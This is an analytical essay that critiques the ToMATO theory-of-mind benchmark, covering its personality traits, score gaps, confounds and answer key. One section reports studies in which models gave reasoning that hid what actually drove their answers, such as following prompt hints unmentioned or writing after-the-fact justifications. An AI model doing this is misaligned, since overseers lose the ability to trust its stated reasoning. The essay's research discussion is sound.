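Personality is only weakly linked to word choice, though. *The kernel of truth in text-based personality assessment* (Koutsoumpis et al., 2022) combined 31 samples with 85,724 participants and examined 52 categories of words, such as words for negative emotions. The strongest correlations with self-reported traits were 0.08 to 0.14, and all 52 categories together explained an average of 5.1% of the variation in a trait. Under the usual statistical assumptions, that would be enough to place about 57% of people on the correct side of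 the average, compared with 50% by guessing.

When other people rated the personalities, the correlations were higher, at 0.18 to 0.39, and the word categories explained 38.5% of the variation. Some of this may reflect real insight by the observers. But observers also share ideas about how a neurotic person talks, and only 20 of the 260 possible links between a trait and a word category held for both self-reports and observer reports. ToMATO's human judges are also observers, so such shared ideas could partly explain their success rates.

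Language models also have difficulty inferring real people's personalities from their writing. In *Large Language Models Can Infer Psychological Dispositions of Social Media Users* (2023), GPT-4's estimates of users' traits from their posts correlated with the users' own reports at only 0.31 on average.

Prompted personalities can be much more obvious than real ones. Frisch and Giulianelli compared a "creative" profile, high in all five traits, with an "analytical" one, low in all five. A simple classifier using only counts of word categories could tell which profile had written a story 98.5% of the time. The two profiles are unusually easy to separate because they differ in all five traits at once, and an 800-word story provides many words to count. Even so, real personalities are much harder to detect from word counts. Neurotic people are more neurotic in some conversations than in others,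 but in Nagao and colleagues' English chats, all 60 dialogues with a neurotic prompt received the maximum score for neuroticism, even when the prompt also asked for a rational style.

Simulated surveys show similar exaggeration. *LLM Social Simulations Are a Promising Research Method* (2025) cites work that found much larger correlations between different personality traits in models than in people. In *Overstating Attitudes, Ignoring Networks* (2026), believing misinformation and sharing it were much more closely linked among simulated respondents than among real ones. The simulated respondents' answers were also far more predictable from their characteristics.

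Models may also lose some of the subtler signs of personality. *Secret Keepers* (2024) compared people's writing with models' rephrasings of it. Neuroticism was still linked to negative emotion words after the rephrasing, but its link to words for anger disappeared, as did a weak link between openness and long words. A model that writes a character from scratch might similarly keep the obvious signs and miss the subtler ones.

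The personalities in ToMATO are probably exaggerated, but Shinoda and colleagues didn't measure this by comparing their trait effects with human ones. The success rates in their paired comparison are well below 98.5%, so the characters may not be caricatures. Some exaggeration would make the personalities easier for a test-taking model to detect. But a model that correctly reads an obviously neurotic character may still misread a real person whose neuroticism hardly shows in any one conversation.

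One remedy is to replace the adjectives with examples of human writing. *BIG5-CHAT* (2024) trains models on data that draw on how people with different traits write. The resulting text differs between high and low levels of a trait in many of the ways that human studies report. This is evidence that the differences go in the right direction, which is easier to achieve than the right size.

### Do the traits fade?

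A model assigned a disagreeable personality may start out in character and end up sounding like a helpful chatbot. *Attractor States Emerge in Multi-Turn LLM Conversations* (2026) cites a 2024 experiment by Li and colleagues in which Llama 2 talked to itself and drifted significantly from its instructions within eight rounds. One explanation, which *Prompting Against Persona Drift* (2026) attributes to the same researchers, is that the system prompt has less influence as the conversation gets longer.

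In the long dialogues of *Persistent Personas?* (2025), the characters' questionnaire scores drifted from their assigned personalities towards the scores of the same model with no persona. This drift was most pronounced in conversations with a goal, and every ToMATO character has a goal.

Speakers may also become more alike. When Frisch and Giulianelli had each profile write a story in response to one by the other profile, their classifier's accuracy dropped from 98.5% to 66.15%, so a single exchange removed most of the difference in wording. The study used GPT-3.5, an old model, and the shared subject matter probably explains some of the change.

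ToMATO's conversations have seven turns for each speaker after the opening greetings, which makes them about as long as those in which Llama 2 drifted. A later Llama model generated them, though, and the running record of a character's thoughts may help keep the model in role. Shinoda and colleagues' judges looked at whole conversations, so their results don't show whether the traits were as clear at the end as at the beginning. Comparing early turns with late ones would be an easy way to find out.

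Fading personalities would affect the questions as well as the realism of the characters. The options are one character's thoughts from different turns. If an anxious character calms down because Llama gradually stops following the assigned personality, a reader could match anxious options to early turns and calm options to late ones. The reader would then get credit for following a change of mood that nothing in the conversation caused.

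### Can helpful models play disagreeable people?

Eight of ToMATO's 15 trait profiles are disagreeable, and the generator is a model trained to be helpful. Han and colleagues compared six models' questionnaire answers before and after such training, and found them about half a standard deviation higher in agreeableness and a full standard deviation lower in neuroticism afterwards. Not every chatbot describes itself as agreeable, however. *LLMs Simulate Big Five Personality Traits* (Sorokovikova, Rezagholi and colleagues, 2024) reports agreeableness scores on a five-point scale of about 4.2 for GPT-4 and 4.5 for Mixtral, but only about 2.7 for Llama 2, a predecessor of ToMATO's generator.

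A model's default personality needn't prevent it from playing a different one, but the more direct evidence, from role-play, is mostly discouraging. *Too Good to be Bad* (2025) tested models on characters of varying morality and concluded that safety training makes their villains and morally ambiguous characters less convincing. Playing a blunt colleague or a stubborn buyer conflicts much less with safety training than playing a murderer does. But the colleague still has to be unpleasant to somebody, and *Prompting Against Persona Drift* suggests that sycophancy may pull models away from personas that depart from socially expected behaviour. In Frisch and Giulianelli's experiment, questionnaire scores were less stable for the analytical profile, which included being antagonistic, than for the agreeable, creative one. The analytical scores moved away from the assigned profile even after the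 model wrote a story alone, so a friendly partner wasn't the cause.

In ToMATO's own evaluation, agreeableness was among the traits that judges recognised most often, but they only had to say which of two versions of a character was more agreeable. A judge could succeed by choosing a warm version over one that was polite but slightly cool, so the "disagreeable" character might still have been nicer than most people. Before concluding anything about models' understanding of disagreeable people, researchers would need to rate these characters one at a time, on the same scale as people in recorded conversations.

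## What do the scores, and the gaps between personalities, show?

Shinoda and colleagues conclude from ToMATO's scores that language models understand the characters less well than people do, and that the models understand some personalities less well than others. The evidence for the first conclusion is fairly good, at least for models from 2024. The second depends on comparing questions about, say, neurotic characters with questions about stable ones, but those questions differ in much more than neuroticism.

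### Models and people

Shinoda and colleagues tested nine models, all from 2024 or earlier. They also had workers on Amazon Mechanical Turk, an online marketplace for small tasks, answer 480 questions, and they calculated a word-overlap baseline, the score from always choosing the option that shares the most words with the question. The table shows the percentage of correct answers. The last three columns are averages of the published scores across the five kinds of mental state.

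| Test-taker | Overall, as published | First-order | Second-order | False beliefs only |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Human workers | 87.3 | 93.8 | 86.9 | 81.3 |
| Llama-3.1-70B | 77.9 | 82.7 | 73.4 | 65.0 |
| Llama-3-70B (the generator) | 76.0 | 81.3 | 71.1 | 62.7 |
| Gemma 2 9B | 75.4 | 80.0 | 71.3 | 62.5 |
| GPT-4o mini | 73.5 | 77.8 | 69.5 | 62.0 |
| Mixtral 8x7B | 61.4 | 65.3 | 57.8 | 46.8 |
| Mistral 7B | 60.9 | 65.6 | 56.6 | 46.2 |
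| GPT-3.5 Turbo | 55.8 | 60.5 | 51.7 | 41.7 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 55.2 | 64.1 | 47.0 | 40.5 |
| Llama-3-8B | 47.5 | 54.7 | 40.9 | 32.7 |
| Word overlap | 36.8 | 37.1 | 36.0 | 36.9 |
| Guessing | 25.0 | 25.0 | 25.0 | 25.0 |

In the published overall scores, people lead the best model by 9.4 points, but the human score was calculated differently. It averages 15 sets of 32 questions, and five of those sets contain only false-belief questions. The second-order sets already include such questions, so these difficult questions get extra weight in the human average but not in the models' averages. Without the five extra sets, people got 289 of 320 questions right, or 90.3%, which makes their lead about 12 points. The 95% interval for that score is 87% to 93%, so the choice of questions probably doesn't explain the lead.

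Other features of the comparison favour people. Shinoda and colleagues dropped questions when most annotators rejected the recorded answer, which removed many of the questions that people would have been marked wrong on. They also say that they settled human judgements by majority vote unless otherwise noted, and they note no exception here. The human score may therefore reflect the majority vote of a small panel, which would usually do better than one person.

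The human workers were particularly far ahead on first-order knowledge, where they scored 96.9% and Llama-3.1-70B scored 74.8%. On first-order desires, they led by only about five points. Since the workers found the knowledge questions easy, bad questions probably don't explain all of the models' errors there. But a set of 32 questions is too small for fine comparisons. For example, on false beliefs about emotions, GPT-4o mini scored 72.0% and the workers scored 71.9%, but the workers' confidence interval runs from 55% to 84%.

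### Newer models and different prompts

We can infer little about current models from these results. Shinoda, Hojo and colleagues (2026), in *Let's Put Ourselves in Sally's Shoes*, reran ToMATO, but with five of the same models. Other tests provide indirect evidence. In *Reasoning Promotes Robustness in Theory of Mind Tasks*, de Haan, van der Putten and van Duijn (2026) gave newer models the Sally-Anne task, stories involving sarcasm and double bluff, and newly written variations on simple theory-of-mind problems. Reasoning models, which work through a problem before answering, handled changes to the prompt or the task better. De Haan and colleagues think these models find the right answer more reliably, without having a fundamentally new form of theory of mind.

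Reasoning models would therefore probably do better on ToMATO than the models in the table. But anyone testing them would need to check whether the models' training data included the questions, because the dataset and its answers have been public since 2025.

The 2026 study is more useful as evidence of how much a score depends on the prompt. Shinoda and colleagues started the model's answer with "Let's put ourselves in Ethan's shoes", changing the name to fit the question, and let the model continue. This raised Llama-3-8B's first-order score from 54.9% to 67.5%, but Llama-3-70B's only from 81.4% to 83.1%. The smaller model, at least, could do much better than its original score.

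Adding "Let's think step-by-step" to the end of the prompt had the opposite effect. GPT-4o mini fell from 77.7% to 50.5%, and Llama-3-8B fell to 25.6%, about what guessing would give. But Llama-3-8B scored 64.0% when the researchers put the same phrase at the start of its answer instead.

The instruction probably disrupted the format of the answers more than the models' understanding. The scoring program that Shinoda and colleagues released with ToMATO takes the first bracketed letter in a response as the answer. If a model discusses options A to D in order before choosing one, the program records A, which is correct a quarter of the time. This would explain Llama-3-8B's score if the 2026 study used the same rule.

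### The gaps between personalities

To measure robustness to personality, Shinoda and colleagues split the questions by the traits of the character whose mental state they concern. GPT-4o mini answered 79.3% of first-order questions correctly for agreeable characters and 76.3% for disagreeable ones. On second-order questions, it scored 71.0% for stable characters and 63.0% for neurotic ones. The table gives the gaps in percentage points, which are positive when the model scored higher for the first group in the row.

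| Comparison | GPT-4o mini, first-order | GPT-4o mini, second-order | Mean of nine models, first-order | Mean of nine models, second-order | Word overlap, first-order | Word overlap, second-order |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Open − closed | −1.0 | 0.6 | 0.1 | 1.7 | −0.1 | 3.6 |
| Conscientious − unconscientious | 3.2 | 6.1 | 3.8 | 4.4 | 1.6 | 1.5 |
| Extraverted − introverted | 2.3 | 0.8 | 1.8 | 0.6 | 0.6 | 4.0 |
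| Agreeable − disagreeable | 3.0 | 1.4 | 3.0 | 3.2 | 2.6 | 1.5 |
| Stable − neurotic | 2.6 | 8.0 | 4.3 | 4.7 | 3.2 | 4.3 |

All nine models did worse on unconscientious, disagreeable and neurotic characters, for both first-order and second-order questions. Shinoda and colleagues conclude from these gaps that the models are not robust to differences in personality.

This conclusion would be reasonable if the questions in the two groups were equally difficult apart from the trait, but there are several other possible explanations. The gaps are large enough to matter, because a model that misread neurotic people eight percentage points more often than others would be a worse counsellor or negotiator for them.

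### Could the gaps be chance?

Shinoda and colleagues give each score with a standard deviation over five runs, such as 79.3 ± 0.4 for GPT-4o mini on agreeable characters. The deviation only measures how much a model's score changes when it answers the same questions again, so a small deviation isn't enough to show that a three-point gap is reliable. A model that always gave the same answers would have a deviation of zero, even on a ten-question test. A claim about agreeable characters in general also depends on how much the score would change with different questions.

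That depends on the number of questions in each group, which the paper omits but the scores imply. GPT-4o mini's score on all second-order questions is the average of its scores on neurotic and stable characters, weighted by the number of questions. If $p$ is the share of questions about neurotic characters, then

$$63.0\,p + 71.0\,(1-p) = 69.5,$$

which gives $p \approx 0.19$, or about 500 of the 2,725 questions. The other models' scores imply similar numbers.

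With groups of these sizes, the 95% interval is roughly 3 to 13 points for GPT-4o mini's eight-point gap, and just below zero to about six points for its three-point gap between agreeable and disagreeable characters. Chance could therefore explain the smaller gap, but probably not the larger one.

Even these intervals are too narrow, because they treat every question as independent. SOTOPIA has 40 characters, so if each appears equally often, the 500 questions about neurotic characters concern only seven or eight of them. An unusual job or a vague way of talking might make one of these characters hard to understand, which would affect dozens of questions. A correlation of only 0.03 between answers about the same character would widen the interval for the eight-point gap enough to reach zero.

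All nine models answered the same questions, so their agreement is weaker evidence than it seems. If the questions about neurotic characters happened to be harder, every model would do worse on them. In the 2026 study, Shinoda and colleagues found almost the same gap for GPT-4o mini (71.0% against 62.8%), but they used the same questions and the same version of the model, so their result doesn't rule out this explanation either.

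### Neurotic or unconscientious?

All of ToMATO's neurotic characters are also unconscientious, so only a comparison among the seven unconscientious profiles could separate neuroticism from low conscientiousness. Shinoda and colleagues list these profiles as follows.

| Openness | Extraversion | Agreeableness | Neuroticism |
|---|---|---|---|
| open | extraverted | agreeable | neurotic |
| open | introverted | agreeable | neurotic |
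| open | extraverted | disagreeable | stable |
| open | introverted | disagreeable | stable |
| closed | extraverted | agreeable | neurotic |
| closed | extraverted | disagreeable | neurotic |
| closed | introverted | disagreeable | neurotic |

No two rows differ only in the last column, neuroticism, so anyone who knows a character's other four traits can work out whether the character is neurotic. For example, an open, extraverted, agreeable character is neurotic, but the nearest stable character is also disagreeable. The eight conscientious profiles are all stable. No analysis of ToMATO can therefore isolate the effect of neuroticism without assuming something about the effects of the other traits.

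The other traits are easier to study because seven pairs of profiles differ only in extraversion, five only in openness, five only in agreeableness and two only in conscientiousness. Shinoda and colleagues compared scores between all the characters high in a trait and all those low in it, but they could have compared scores within these pairs.

Their published averages still allow a rough check on neuroticism. About 52% of the second-order questions on unconscientious characters concern neurotic ones, and the remaining 48% concern stable ones. GPT-4o mini scored 65.6% on all of these questions and 63.0% on the neurotic part, so its score on the stable part must have been about

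$$\frac{65.6 - 0.52 \times 63.0}{0.48} \approx 68.4.$$

The same calculation for Llama-3.1-70B gives 69.9%.

| Second-order score | Conscientious and stable | Unconscientious and stable | Unconscientious and neurotic |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o mini | 71.7% | about 68.4% | 63.0% |
| Llama-3.1-70B | 75.7% | about 69.9% | 69.3% |

For Llama-3.1-70B, the gap between stable and neurotic characters is 5.1 points overall but about 0.6 points among unconscientious characters. GPT-4o mini's gap falls from 8.0 to about 5.4 points. The average gap across the nine models and both kinds of question falls from about 4.5 to about 2 points. More than half of the apparent effect of neuroticism is therefore associated with differences in conscientiousness. The rest may not be due to neuroticism either, because the stable characters in this comparison are all open and disagreeable.

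Neuroticism may also account for part of the conscientiousness gap, because it is easier to notice in the dialogue than conscientiousness.

### Traits, people and kinds of question

Each character's traits also come with a fixed age and job. In *Sotopia artifacts*, a release of SOTOPIA's data, Oliver Smith is a 43-year-old police officer who is closed to experience, conscientious, extraverted, disagreeable and emotionally stable. At most 40 characters cover the 15 personality profiles, fewer than three per profile on average, so a profile's score may depend more on its characters' other details, such as age and job, than on their traits.

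The same entry describes Smith as "introverted and organized", although his extraversion setting is high. ToMATO's prompts include the setting and leave out the description, so the contradiction doesn't affect the dialogue. But it suggests that nobody chose the settings for a controlled comparison of personalities.

The code that Shinoda and colleagues released covers all five kinds of mental state for every pair of characters, so the candidate questions are balanced. An excess of knowledge questions, which models find hard, is therefore at most a minor reason for neurotic characters to score lower.

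The checks that followed removed about half of the candidate questions, which could have upset the balance. For instance, they kept 53% of the first-order questions about intentions but 40% of those about desires. Any imbalance probably had little effect on the gaps. GPT-4o mini's first-order scores range from 73.3% for knowledge to 81.9% for desires, so switching a tenth of a group's questions from knowledge to desires would change the group's score by less than a point.

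False beliefs could matter more. In Shinoda and colleagues' 2026 study, GPT-4o mini scored 72.5% on second-order questions where the character had read the partner correctly and 62.0% where the character had misread the partner. About 30% of second-order questions are the harder kind. If neurotic characters misread their partners half the time, their higher share of hard questions would account for about two points of the eight-point gap. The paper doesn't report the number of false beliefs by trait, but anyone could count them in the released data.

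Second-order questions add a further complication because they involve two personalities. Ethan's guess about what Liam feels depends on both Ethan's temperament and how openly Liam shows his feelings. The comparison by trait appears to use only the guesser's personality and let the partner's vary.

### Are some characters harder for anyone to understand?

Shinoda and colleagues suggest that models do better on extraverts because extraverts express their emotions more and so are easier to read. They cite a 2002 meta-analysis by Heidi and Ronald Riggio on expressiveness, extraversion and neuroticism. The scores fit this explanation fairly well. The average gap for extraversion is 1.8 points on first-order questions, where expressing one's feelings should help the reader most, but only 0.6 points on second-order questions, which concern a character's guesses about somebody else.

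But this explanation undermines the claim about robustness, because if it is right, human readers should also do worse on introverts. Similar explanations are possible for the other traits. A disagreeable negotiator may conceal more, and an anxious person's guesses about other people may have little to do with what those people have said.

The word-overlap baseline provides some evidence that the questions about neurotic characters differ from those about stable ones. It involves no understanding of the characters, but it scores 3.2 points lower on neurotic characters for first-order questions and 4.3 points lower for second-order ones. Neurotic characters' recorded thoughts seem to overlap less with what they say next. These differences are small enough to be chance, but even so, they are present in the questions the models answered and could have affected the models' scores.

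The best evidence for the robustness claim is that the gaps differ between models. On second-order questions, the gap between stable and neurotic characters is 0.8 points for Mistral 7B and 8.0 for GPT-4o mini. Both models answered the same questions, so question difficulty can't fully explain the gaps. Mistral still scored lower on neurotic characters, at 55.9% compared with GPT-4o mini's 63.0%. Its gap may be small simply because it also misses many of the easier questions about stable characters.

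A comparison with people would help most, but Shinoda and colleagues don't give human scores by trait. Their human data probably wouldn't settle the question anyway, because only about 60 of the workers' 320 second-order questions (including the extra false-belief sets) would concern neurotic characters.

### Can a model find the answer without understanding?

A model might also score well by using patterns in the questions. Shinoda and colleagues looked for words that appear in correct options significantly more or less often than expected by chance. Such words made up 1.16% of the vocabulary in ToMATO's options, compared with 3.34% in SocialIQa, 4.49% in FANToM and 6.04% in ToMBench, a human-written theory-of-mind test.

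ToMATO does well at avoiding verbal clues because it takes its wrong options from thoughts that are right answers to other questions. Each character has seven thoughts in a conversation, and each thought is the right answer to one question. For each question, the code draws three wrong options from the six thoughts that are wrong for that question, so each of those thoughts has a one-in-two chance of appearing. Across the seven questions, a thought is therefore a right option once and a wrong option three times on average. A word such as "worried" will appear in wrong options about three times as often as in right ones, as expected in a four-option test without verbal clues. This supports the claim that the items are sound puzzles.

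However, this check considers each word by itself, so it misses clues that come from reading an option together with the question. Every question quotes what the character said right after the thought. The quoted line and the thought often share words, which is why the word-overlap baseline reaches 36.8% without the rest of the conversation. Some of this overlap is legitimate, since people often say what they are thinking. But a language model could probably score considerably higher than this baseline using only the quoted line. Shinoda and colleagues don't report a score with the transcript removed. If a model did almost as well without the transcript, ToMATO would mainly test whether models can match a thought to a sentence, and would require little understanding of how a conversation develops.

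### Does the test favour models like its generator?

A model may also score well by relying on familiar patterns in the generator's writing. Llama-3-70B wrote both the conversations and the answers. It and its successor, Llama-3.1-70B, got the two highest scores. Shinoda and colleagues acknowledge that comparing Llama models with others on this test is unfair.

A Llama model could have an advantage because it may share the generator's tendencies, such as the feelings it typically attributes to a friend who offers help. Language models also generate text by choosing likely continuations, so a Llama model is likely to assign a high probability to a thought that Llama wrote.

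The scores suggest that any advantage is limited. Llama-3-70B failed to recognise its own recorded thought on 24% of the questions, and it scored only 0.6 points higher than Gemma 2 9B, a much smaller model from another company. The small Llama models came last, so belonging to the same family is not enough for a high score. Still, Llama-3-70B might have scored below Gemma without an advantage.

An experiment could measure the advantage by having Gemma generate a second version of the test and giving both versions to both models. Let $s_{LG}$ be Llama's score on Gemma's version, with the other scores named in the same way. The advantage is then

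$$(s_{LL} - s_{GL}) - (s_{LG} - s_{GG}),$$

which is Llama's lead over Gemma on Llama's version minus its lead on Gemma's version. If one model is simply better, its lead should be about the same on both versions, and the result should be near zero. A clearly positive result would mean that models do better on text of their own.

Shinoda and colleagues fine-tuned Llama-3-8B, giving it extra training on 7,000 new questions made by the same method. The scenarios in these questions came from four of SOTOPIA's eight sources. After this training, the model's score rose from 50.3% to 74.6% on ToMATO questions from those four sources, and from 44.8% to 67.9% on questions from the other four. But its score on SocialIQa, the test of social common sense, fell from 63.9% to 46.7%.

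The model's SocialIQa score fell by 17 points after the training, which suggests that the training did not teach it to understand people better. Shinoda and colleagues describe this as overfitting to ToMATO. The model probably learned how the thoughts Llama-3-70B writes for its characters relate to their words, which helps only on tests written by the same model.

The trained model probably didn't just memorise scenes, because its score rose almost as much on sources left out of training as on those included. Zhou and colleagues created only 90 scenarios, so the training and test questions may share some scenes, with different characters. The questions from the sources left out of training also came from the same generator and templates.

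Training may not explain all of the change in scores, however. Shinoda and colleagues showed the untrained model the answer options and had it write a letter, but they left the options out of the trained model's prompt and counted the option to which it gave the highest probability as its answer. This difference matters because Llama-3-8B is very sensitive to its prompt. In the 2026 study, they got an average of 62.8% from the untrained model by starting its answer with the sentence about putting ourselves in somebody's shoes. Nearly two-thirds of the apparent gain from training may therefore have been possible without training.

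A model can apparently gain many points on ToMATO without getting better at other social reasoning, so developers should not treat a rise in ToMATO scores after training on similar data as progress in theory of mind. This doesn't mean that GPT-4o mini's or Gemma's scores came from learned patterns in Llama's output, since nobody trained them on this material for the experiment.

### A better test of robustness

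Most of these problems have practical solutions, and Shinoda and colleagues already used part of one when they checked word choice using eight scenarios and all 32 trait profiles. Questions based on conversations like these would be much better for comparing personalities, because each profile would have a partner that differed in just one trait, while the scenario, the other speaker, and the character's name, age and job stayed the same. An eight-point gap between otherwise identical neurotic and stable characters would be hard to attribute to conscientiousness or to one unusual character.

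In *AnaToM*, Suzuki, Ishigaki and Maeda (2025) generate stories with a controlled structure to find out what makes theory-of-mind questions difficult. A test that assigns personalities could control traits for the same purpose.

Eight scenarios would probably be too few. An 80% chance of detecting a gap between 71% and 63% requires about 540 questions in each group, and a gap between 79% and 76% requires about 3,000. One scenario with 32 profiles and seven turns yields 224 candidate questions, of which about 108 would remain if the checks removed the same share as they did for ToMATO. Detecting the larger gap would then take about ten scenarios, and detecting the smaller one about 56. SOTOPIA has enough scenarios for either, and the same questions would work for all five traits because the design is balanced. These numbers assume that questions are independent, but answers about the same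 character or scene may be similar, so the researchers should use several different characters and account for that similarity.

They would also need human answers for every trait, because the robustness claim is about whether models have more trouble than people do. For neuroticism, the relevant quantity is

$$(M_{\text{stable}} - M_{\text{neurotic}}) - (H_{\text{stable}} - H_{\text{neurotic}}),$$

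where $M$ is the model's score and $H$ is the human score on the same questions. If people also do eight points worse on neurotic characters, the result for GPT-4o mini would be zero, and there would be no reason to say that it has a special problem with them. If people do equally well on both groups, the whole eight points would count against the model. ToMATO's published results are compatible with either.

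Collecting the human answers would be the expensive part. A cheaper first step would be to have people answer a few hundred of ToMATO's existing questions, drawn from pairs of profiles whose personalities differ only in agreeableness or extraversion. The characters would still differ in age and occupation, and testing neuroticism would require new conversations. But the results would give a first indication of whether questions about disagreeable characters and introverts are harder for everyone or only for models.

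## Are the recorded thoughts a sound answer key?

Every correct answer in ToMATO comes from a sentence that Llama wrote in brackets before a character spoke. The items are sound puzzles only if those sentences can be treated as the truth about what the characters were thinking.

The best argument for ToMATO's recorded thoughts is that Llama writes each one before the utterance, so nobody has to reconstruct it afterwards. A transcript of people talking doesn't include their thoughts, so researchers have to ask the speakers later, when they may misremember, or ask other people to guess. Guesses would make the test circular, because the "right" answer would be whatever most readers inferred. ToMATO avoids both problems, and its thoughts can be surprising enough that a whole panel of readers could be wrong about them.

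Because the characters are fictional, Llama's account of their feelings is as authoritative as a novelist's. Part of the benchmark in *Guess What I am Thinking* (Xu, Wang and colleagues, 2025), which has 6,058 entries from 76 books, relies on the novelist's authority by comparing the thoughts that models write for literary characters with the characters' original monologues. But a novelist can revise a scene until the thoughts and the speech fit together, while Llama writes each thought only once, so the fit depends on how much the thought influences the next line.

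### Does the thought shape the utterance?

A model's chain of thought is the reasoning it writes before its answer. This reasoning is faithful if it reflects what led to the answer, but often it does not. *Legibility is Not Interpretability* (2026) reviews experiments in which models followed a hint in the prompt without mentioning it in their reasoning, and others in which a model kept writing long after it had settled on an answer. *One Faithful Pass Over the Cuckoo's Nest* (2026) describes a study in which Anthropic traced the internal workings of Claude 3.5 Haiku. In some cases, the model wrote a plausible argument for an answer it had reached in a different way, and the text gave no sign of this.

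In their 2026 study, Shinoda and colleagues acknowledge the problem for the models taking the test. They had GPT-4o mini compare explanations that Llama-3-8B gave for the same correct answers under two prompts. Accuracy tended to improve most where GPT-4o mini more often judged the new prompt's explanations to be more faithful. But a judge that only reads the text can't detect the kind of invention Anthropic found. The same doubt applies to the answer key, since a Llama model also wrote the recorded thoughts.

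*Faithfulness as Information Flow* (2026) describes the problem in terms of two routes. A prompt $P$ can influence an answer $A$ through the written reasoning $C$, or it can bypass the reasoning:

$$P \to C \to A \qquad \text{or} \qquad P \to A$$

In ToMATO, $P$ is the character's instructions and the conversation so far, $C$ is the thought, and $A$ is the utterance. Suppose the man selling the antique chair thinks "I feel nervous about this" and then says he can't go below $90. The goal in his prompt explains the remark without the thought.

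The prompt tells the model to speak "based on your thought", but an instruction may not be enough to make its speech depend on the thought. *Measuring and curing reasoning rigidity* (2026) tested DeepSeek-V3.2 on judging whether short texts were positive or negative. Telling the model to explain why each step of its reasoning was necessary made it write more steps, but a measure of how much its answer depended on the steps rose only from 14.1% to 15.4%.

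ToMATO's thoughts probably have more influence than that. A model classifying sentiment only has to choose between positive and negative, and a capable one may have the answer before it writes anything. There are many reasonable replies to a friend who offers help, so a thought has much more room to influence the reply. *Lie to Me* (2026) cites evidence that faithfulness depends on the model, the task and the structure of the reasoning, so results from classification may not carry over to conversation. It is also mildly encouraging that Kocielnik and colleagues found that models act more consistently with intentions that are still in their context.

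ToMATO also doesn't ask why Llama wrote a line. It asks what the character had in mind, and within the fiction Llama's sentence can settle that even if it had no effect on the line. The difficulty is for the reader, who has to infer the thought from what the character said. Let $m$ be the recorded thought, $m'$ a wrong option, $u$ the utterance, and $h$ everything that came before the thought. By Bayes' rule,

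$$\frac{P(m \mid u, h)}{P(m' \mid u, h)} = \frac{P(m \mid h)}{P(m' \mid h)} \times \frac{P(u \mid m, h)}{P(u \mid m', h)}.$$

The left side is how much more likely the recorded thought is than the wrong option, given what the character then said. The first fraction on the right is how much better the recorded thought fits the conversation so far than the wrong option does. The last fraction is how much more likely the line quoted in the question is after the recorded thought than after the wrong option. If the thought had no influence on the line, this fraction is 1, and the line provides no evidence about the answer. The reader can then rely only on the rest of the conversation, without the goal and personality that Llama had.

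Llama's weights are public, so anyone could estimate that last fraction by replacing the recorded thought in the brackets with each wrong option and measuring how far the probability of the recorded utterance falls. *Position* (2026) describes a similar test of faithfulness, which changes the factors presented as decisive in a model's reasoning and checks whether the model's behaviour changes to match. Applied to ToMATO, such a test would identify questions where the thought had no detectable effect on the utterance, without relying on readers' opinions.

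### Are people's reports any worse?

Shinoda and colleagues cite *Telling More Than We Can Know* (1977) in arguing against self-reports. In that paper, Nisbett and Wilson argued that people who explain their own behaviour usually don't observe its causes. They choose a plausible cause, and are right when it happens to be the real one. For example, insomniacs tended to blame stress or anxiety for their sleeplessness and overlook smaller causes, such as an overheated room.

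But this argument is about why people do things, and ToMATO's questions are about what characters feel, want or intend. Nisbett and Wilson write that people's knowledge of their own emotions, evaluations and plans is at least better than an observer's. Their paper is therefore a weak reason to prefer a model's thoughts to people's reports for these questions.

Some of the experiments they review do cast doubt on reports of feelings and opinions. In one, people agreed to repeat a task that involved painful electric shocks. Those with a poor reason for agreeing then reacted less strongly to the shocks than those with a good reason, but did not report significantly less pain. In another, people changed their opinions after writing an essay against their own views, then said they had held the new opinion a week earlier. Reports from memory seem particularly risky, which supports recording thoughts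 at the time, as ToMATO does.

Nisbett and Wilson's theory may describe Llama better than it describes people. Ethan doesn't exist, so Llama can't observe his feelings and can only write what somebody in his position would plausibly feel. Nisbett and Wilson expect observers to give the same explanations as the person concerned when they share ideas about cause and effect. Similarly, a reader who shares Llama's assumptions about how friends react will often guess the recorded thought. Knowing what people typically feel is part of theory of mind, but an answer key built this way probably contains few of the unusual reactions that make real people hard to understand.

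### When more than one option is true

Even an authoritative thought is a poor answer if the wrong options are also true. The wrong options are thoughts the same character had at other turns, and Shinoda and colleagues' code excludes one only if its wording is identical to the right answer's. The prompt also requires Llama to write a different thought at every turn. If a character is worried throughout a conversation, Llama must word that worry in seven ways, and the code treats them as seven different thoughts.

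Questions about knowledge are especially vulnerable, because people don't usually forget things during a short conversation. If a buyer learns at the second turn that the chair belonged to the seller's grandmother, he still knows it at the sixth. For a question about turn $i$, the code draws three wrong options from six other thoughts, of which $i - 1$ come from earlier turns. The expected number of wrong options from earlier turns is therefore

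$$3 \times \frac{i-1}{6} = \frac{i-1}{2},$$

which averages 1.5 over the seven turns. Before any filtering, half of the wrong options in knowledge questions are things the character already "knew" at an earlier turn. Some will have become outdated, such as knowing that the seller won't lower the price, but many will still be true. Lasting desires, such as wanting to sell for $90, raise the same problem.

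A wrong answer on ToMATO is not always a failure to understand the character. A reader who picks a thought the character did have a minute earlier gets the same zero as one who has misunderstood the character completely. A defender could reply that the instructions ask for "the most probable answer", so the right option only has to fit the moment best. That could justify marking the earlier thought wrong, but it would not show that the reader misunderstood the character.

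### What the filter removed

Shinoda and colleagues tried to remove bad questions by having three annotators and GPT-4o mini check each one. A majority of the annotators agreed that the recorded answer was the only correct one for 91.7% of the 11,200 candidate questions, or about 10,270, but the finished test has 5,401.

Separate checks for consistency and harmful content removed 47 of the 800 conversations. With 14 questions each, these account for at most 658 of the missing questions. GPT-4o mini's vote must have removed the rest:

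$$10{,}270 - 658 - 5{,}401 = 4{,}211.$$

The model threw out at least 44% of the questions that a majority of annotators had approved in the conversations Shinoda and colleagues kept. The share could be higher, because the annotators may have already rejected some of the 658.

One possible explanation is that the annotators were too lenient. They were asked to confirm that the right option was right and the wrong ones wrong, which suggests that they knew the recorded answer when they judged it. Accepting an answer as reasonable is easier than finding it unaided. Given how often several options could be true, 91.7% is suspiciously high, and GPT-4o mini may have flagged many ambiguous questions that the annotators accepted.

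The other possibility is that people understood thoughts that GPT-4o mini couldn't. Such questions would be the best evidence of a gap between people and models, and the filter would have deleted them. GPT-4o mini was later one of the nine models that took the test. If it would have got only a quarter of the 4,211 removed questions right, by guessing, its score on everything the annotators approved would be about

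$$\frac{0.735 \times 5{,}401 + 0.25 \times 4{,}211}{9{,}612} \approx 52\%$$

instead of the published 73.5%. If it would have got half of them right, its score would be about 63%. People's scores might fall too, so the effect on the gap is uncertain. Having people answer a few hundred of the removed questions without seeing the key would show which explanation accounts for more of them.

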